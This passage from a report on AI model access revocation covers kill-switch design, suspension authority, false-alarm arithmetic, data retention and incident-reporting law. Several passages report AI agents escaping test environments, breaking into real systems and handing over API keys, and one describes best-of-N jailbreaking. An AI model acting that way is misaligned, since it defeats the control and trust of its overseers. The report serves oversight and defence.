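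Limiting the size of a revocation order would contain mistakes that pass the other checks. Cloudflare now plans a circuit breaker that stops withdrawals when they happen too fast or affect too much. Its faulty task withdrew about 22 blocks a minute, so a breaker set at 50 blocks would have stopped it in under three minutes. An AI provider's limit should count the people affected, not the entries in the order, because a single entry can turn off a model for millions. An order above the limit could proceed with a second person's approval, so the provider could still close a pool of 5,000 fraudulent accounts or withdraw a whole model.

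The path can also include a very short trial. The provider sends the denial to 1% of its servers, waits five seconds, and sends it to the rest if those servers don't crash. This would catch a fault like Google's, which crashed the software as soon as it read the data, but not a fault that takes minutes to appear. The wait uses only a sixth of the 30-second push delay.

If a server receives a list it can't read, it should keep the last good one. Cloudflare has adopted this rule, which it calls "fail stale", for its settings. But an old list of denials lacks any names added since. A server that hasn't had a valid update for, say, two minutes should therefore stop serving the restricted model and continue serving the others. Honest users of the restricted model would sometimes lose access because of a technical fault. That seems acceptable for a model used by fifty organizations, but it would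 be hard to justify for one with hundreds of millions of users.

Staff also need a way to reach the controls when the provider's normal login system is down. Cloudflare uses its own products to protect its internal tools, so a failure of those products could lock out the engineers needed to repair them. The company has built backup ways to authorize staff for 18 key services, and on April 7, 2026, more than 200 people took part in a drill.

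Providers should rehearse every switch, since Cloudflare's failed on the one type of rule it had never been tried on. A provider could create test accounts in each region and with each partner, deny one every hour, and measure how long the servers take to refuse it. This would show the real push delay and reveal a broken route before an emergency. The whole-model switch is harder to rehearse, but the provider can practice on a copy of the model that has no customers.

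The test should also cover restoring access, which can be slower than removing it. After an administrator re-enables a disabled account in Microsoft's system, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognize the change, and Exchange takes 35 to 40.

An attacker who got control of the path could still shut out a provider's customers, and even careful testing may miss a fault. But the path can do far less damage than a general system for changing settings, and most orders sent through it would affect one person or one company.

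## Who decides to cut access, on what evidence, and who must be told

Even if a system can block a user within 30 seconds, someone must first order the block. An alert has to reach a person who believes it and has the authority to act on it, which can easily take hours or days.

### What the contracts allow

Providers have given themselves wide powers to suspend customers. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow the company to suspend a business customer if it "reasonably believes" there is a risk to its services, an attack on them, or a breach of its rules. The company promises only "reasonable efforts" to give written notice and accepts no liability for the consequences. Ending the contract usually takes 30 days' notice, so suspension is the practical option in an emergency.

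The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement protects customers a little more. If one end user causes the problem, OpenAI may ask the customer to suspend that person, and may do so itself if the customer doesn't act promptly. OpenAI can also suspend the customer itself to stop a "Security Emergency", without prior notice where reasonably necessary, but it must try to keep the suspension narrow and to help restore access promptly.

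Anthropic's terms send most disputes to arbitration, but either side can still ask a court for "equitable relief", which can include an order to restore access.

Both contracts give these powers to the company as a whole, without specifying which employee may use them or whether a lawyer or an account manager has to agree first. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives the company's Safeguards Team the job of detecting violations and enforcing the rules, but it doesn't cover who is on duty overnight.

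### Who can act at night

A sensible rule would let whoever sees the alert order any cut that is narrow and easy to undo. An analyst on the night shift could suspend one key or one person's access without approval. Cutting off a whole customer would need approval from a duty manager, who could meanwhile call the account manager to find out whether the customer runs something like a hospital system. Withdrawing a model from everyone would need an executive's approval.

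Lawyers can do most of their work beforehand, by writing the suspension clause and agreeing which cases don't require consulting them. Waiting an hour for legal advice is acceptable when a thief is running up a bill. It is much riskier with the hypothetical intruder who needs six hours on average to succeed, because each hour of waiting gives that intruder a 15% chance of success.

A provider would also save time by ranking its models by danger in advance and writing down what the analyst may do at each level. METR had done something similar before a thief took one of its keys, sorting its data and credentials into four levels of sensitivity.

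Some cuts happen without a person deciding. Anthropic already disables the keys that GitHub finds in public code. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another automatic cut, which the company built after its models broke into real systems during outside security tests. A classifier watches for a model trying to escape its test environment, blocks the attempt before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. A false alarm ends one test run, so it makes sense to act first and have a person review the case afterward.

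Human reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic admits in the same post that reviewers dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which kept those environments in use for longer.

### A thousand false alarms

Stolen accounts are rare, so even a good detector mostly flags honest customers. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which thieves have compromised 100. Its detector catches 90% of the compromised accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

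- compromised accounts flagged: 100 × 0.9 = 90
- honest accounts flagged: 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- chance that a flagged account is compromised: 90 ÷ 1,090 ≈ 8%

If the provider banned all 1,090 accounts, it would ban 11 honest customers for every thief. Investigating the accounts first, at half an hour each, would take 545 hours. Meanwhile, the 90 thieves would run up $154,000 an hour in charges if each spent as fast as the one who stole the Gemini key.

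A temporary limit largely avoids both problems. The provider holds each flagged account to its usual rate of use and asks the owner to confirm the recent activity with something a key thief wouldn't have, such as a code sent to the owner's phone.

A full suspension is harder to justify on this evidence. By the earlier rule of thumb for stolen keys, an 8% chance of a theft costing $1,715 an hour justifies a suspension only if the outage would cost the customer less than about $142 an hour.

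The provider could instead make the detector stricter or follow it with a second check. Under the table's assumptions, the strict detector catches 60% of compromised accounts and wrongly flags 0.01% of honest ones. The second check, also under these assumptions, confirms 90% of the flagged compromised accounts and clears 95% of the flagged honest ones, and its errors are independent of the detector's.

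| Method | Compromised accounts found | Honest accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right | Compromised accounts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 90 | 1,000 | 8% | 10 |
| Strict detector | 60 | 100 | 38% | 40 |
| Original detector, then a second check | 81 | 50 | 62% | 19 |

The second check beats the strict detector on every measure. It takes time, but the temporary limit keeps the thieves' spending down while the check runs. Staff then have only 131 accounts to investigate, which takes about 66 hours. They should still investigate before banning anyone, since 50 of those accounts belong to honest customers.

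Anthropic publishes figures on bans but not on alerts, so readers can't tell how often its detectors are wrong. Between July and December 2025, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, or about 3% of those appealed. In the next six months it banned about eight times as many accounts but reversed about 25 times as many bans. It may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or become more willing to grant appeals.

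### When to suspend first

For a highly dangerous model, the provider should suspend access first and investigate afterward, even if most alerts are wrong. Suppose 5,000 people are allowed to use a restricted model, and an intruder has one person's credentials. A detector that flags 0.1% of honest users and has a 90% chance of flagging an intruder would flag about five honest users along with, most likely, the intruder.

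But throttling the intruder would leave the dangerous capability available. During a two-hour investigation, the hypothetical intruder has a 28% chance of succeeding. If success would do $10 million of damage, suspending every flagged user immediately prevents an expected loss of roughly $2.5 million (0.9 × 0.28 × $10 million). The suspension also makes five honest users lose two hours of work each, which costs $2,000 in total at $200 an hour. Suspension would still be the better choice if the damage estimate were a hundred times too high.

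The provider can finish its check before imposing a permanent ban, because the suspension already stops the intruder. It needs enough staff to complete the check within two hours, because security teams that repeatedly lose access to a model during emergencies will stop relying on it.

### Evidence the provider has promised not to keep

Misuse detectors need data, but many business customers had negotiated zero data retention, under which the provider discards prompts and answers once it has responded. A filter can still check each request as it arrives, but the provider can't compare it with earlier ones. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. Checking requests one at a time can easily miss this pattern,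 which is obvious when hundreds are viewed together.

Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and answers from Fable 5, Mythos 5 and their successors for 30 days, whichever platform the customer uses. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the data stays with the cloud company. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the data Anthropic holds. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation in limited cases, such as when an automated system flags it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do.

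Keeping data for 30 days would have covered the three weeks during which a thief used METR's key, but it would have been too short for the full Alibaba campaign and for more than a third of the intrusions Mandiant investigated. Anthropic can keep data for longer during a safety investigation, but that helps only if the investigation starts before the data is deleted.

Regulated businesses in particular found the retention rule difficult. On September 1, Anthropic announced an alternative, which it had designed with more than 100 customers, including large banks. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that works roughly like this:

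1. The customer's prompts and answers go into storage in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys if it wants.
2. Anthropic's automated systems analyze a rolling window of that traffic for serious misuse, including signs of stolen credentials.
3. If they find something, the alert goes to the customer's staff, who investigate it. Nobody at Anthropic has to read the conversations.

The system was due to roll out to customers in phases starting in the fall. In the meantime, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers could use Fable with zero retention. Anthropic's real-time filters still applied, and Anthropic could withdraw the offer in response to misuse. By early December, *API and data retention* listed the new system among Anthropic's standard arrangements. Under it, Anthropic refuses new batch jobs, which as a side effect removes one of the slowest kinds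 of work to stop.

The new system improves privacy but probably lengthens the decision delay. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* warns security teams that "the alert queue is now yours to staff". If an alert arrives at 20:00 on Friday and nobody reads it until 09:00 on Monday, the thief has another 61 hours, worth about $105,000 at the Gemini thief's rate. Anthropic's announcement leaves open whether the company will step in when a customer doesn't respond. Anthropic should step in, at least when the alert concerns stolen credentials, and it could limit the account without reading any prompts.

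OpenAI has been testing a different arrangement, called Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the system sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without revealing the prompts or answers behind it. OpenAI can then act at any hour, but with little evidence. The best design would probably alert both the provider and the customer, so that the provider can limit the account immediately while the customer, which can read the conversations, works out what happened.

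### What partners have to promise

When users reach the model through a contractor or a cloud company, the provider often can't identify the right user or close the right access route without that company's help. The contract has to require that help and specify how quickly it must come.

OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* (2025) requires suppliers to report actual or suspected security incidents within 48 hours, disable a person's credentials within one business day of that person leaving, and provide audit logs on request. The logs must link every privileged action to a named individual. Suppliers must also hold their subcontractors to security terms at least as strict.

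The logging terms are strong, but the deadlines are too long for a dangerous model. A supplier that dismisses someone on Friday evening could leave that person's login working until Monday evening. A supplier that discovers a shared login on Monday morning could wait until Wednesday morning to report it. The terms also define an incident mainly by what happens to OpenAI's data, so a contract with an evaluator should state that unauthorized use of a model is also an incident.

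A first warning may arrive quickly but lack enough information to act on. Securium Academy's *OpenAI Ends Mixpanel Integration After Third-Party Security Incident* reports that Mixpanel, an analytics supplier, discovered a breach on November 9, 2025, and fully briefed OpenAI 16 days later.

For a restricted model, a contract with a cloud company, contractor or evaluator should include at least:

- a right for the provider to suspend the partner, or anyone there, on reasonable suspicion and without notice
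- a deadline for the partner to act, such as 15 minutes for a cloud company to confirm that its servers refuse a user, or an hour for a contractor to name the person behind a login
- a telephone number that someone with the power to act answers at all hours
- access logs that identify each person, with a minimum time for keeping them
- joint drills, including some without warning

A cloud company may resist the first of these because its customers will blame it for the outage. The provider could offer to cover the cost of mistaken suspensions, which would also discourage it from ordering them carelessly.

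In August 2026, Anthropic tightened its rules for organizations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, asking all of them to monitor the tests continuously. If a model goes beyond the permitted scope, the monitor should end the exercise and alert a human. Evaluators should also keep API keys outside the test environment so that an agent can't hand them over, as METR's agent did. These practices mainly address models that exceed their instructions and would do less about an employee who shares a login.

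In a simple drill, the provider calls a partner's emergency number at three on a Sunday morning, asks the partner to block a test account, and measures how long it takes before the servers refuse that account. The partner should also practice restoring service, because this can go wrong even after a correct shutdown. During the attacks on its systems in May, METR took down a public tool with a flaw that could expose unpublished evaluation data, then put it back online a few days later without noticing the flaw. An independent researcher found the flaw and told METR, which saw no sign that the attackers had exploited it.

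### What governments must be told

A provider may also have to report an incident to a government. The main rules for developers of the most capable models stood as follows in December 2026:

| Rule | Status | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Unauthorized access to weights, or loss of control of a model, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
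| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | A critical safety incident, under a law closely modeled on California's | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Reporting duty applies since August 2025 | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" | Without undue delay |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, published July 2025 | The same, including serious cybersecurity breaches such as theft of weights | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 days for a cybersecurity breach |

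California's reporting threshold is very high. The state defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The unauthorized use of Mythos Preview would not have qualified on the published facts, because nobody took the weights and nobody is known to have been hurt. A provider must report stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, and by then the copy may already have spread.

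Developers send their reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, which the Legislature also told to accept reports from the public. According to the text of the law published by Counsel Stack, a report must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The law doesn't require the date unauthorized access ended, so officials couldn't calculate an exposure window from the required items alone.

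The public will learn even less. CalMatters (2025) reported that nobody can get the reports through a public records request. The first annual summary is due on January 1, 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes the consequences of a report as unclear.

New York's deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours, but when it starts matters as much as its length. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the governor's memo, which described an agreement to start the 72 hours when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. A deadline that starts this way gives a developer more time if it investigates slowly, as does DigiCert's way of counting its 24 hours. Legislators then amended the law,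 and the governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Polk.

The EU code is the most useful of these rules for measuring revocation because it calls for the start and end dates of an incident. It also covers stolen weights even if no one has been injured. It is less clear whether a stranger using a valid login counts as a serious cybersecurity breach.

A duty to report an incident doesn't oblige a developer to revoke access. A developer could meet California's deadline by filing its report on the fifteenth day, even if the intruder was still using the model. The EU Act comes closer to requiring revocation, since providers must report possible corrective measures along with the incident, but they could report a measure without carrying it out. By contrast, the export order of June 2026 required Anthropic to cut off users immediately, although there was no intruder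 to report.
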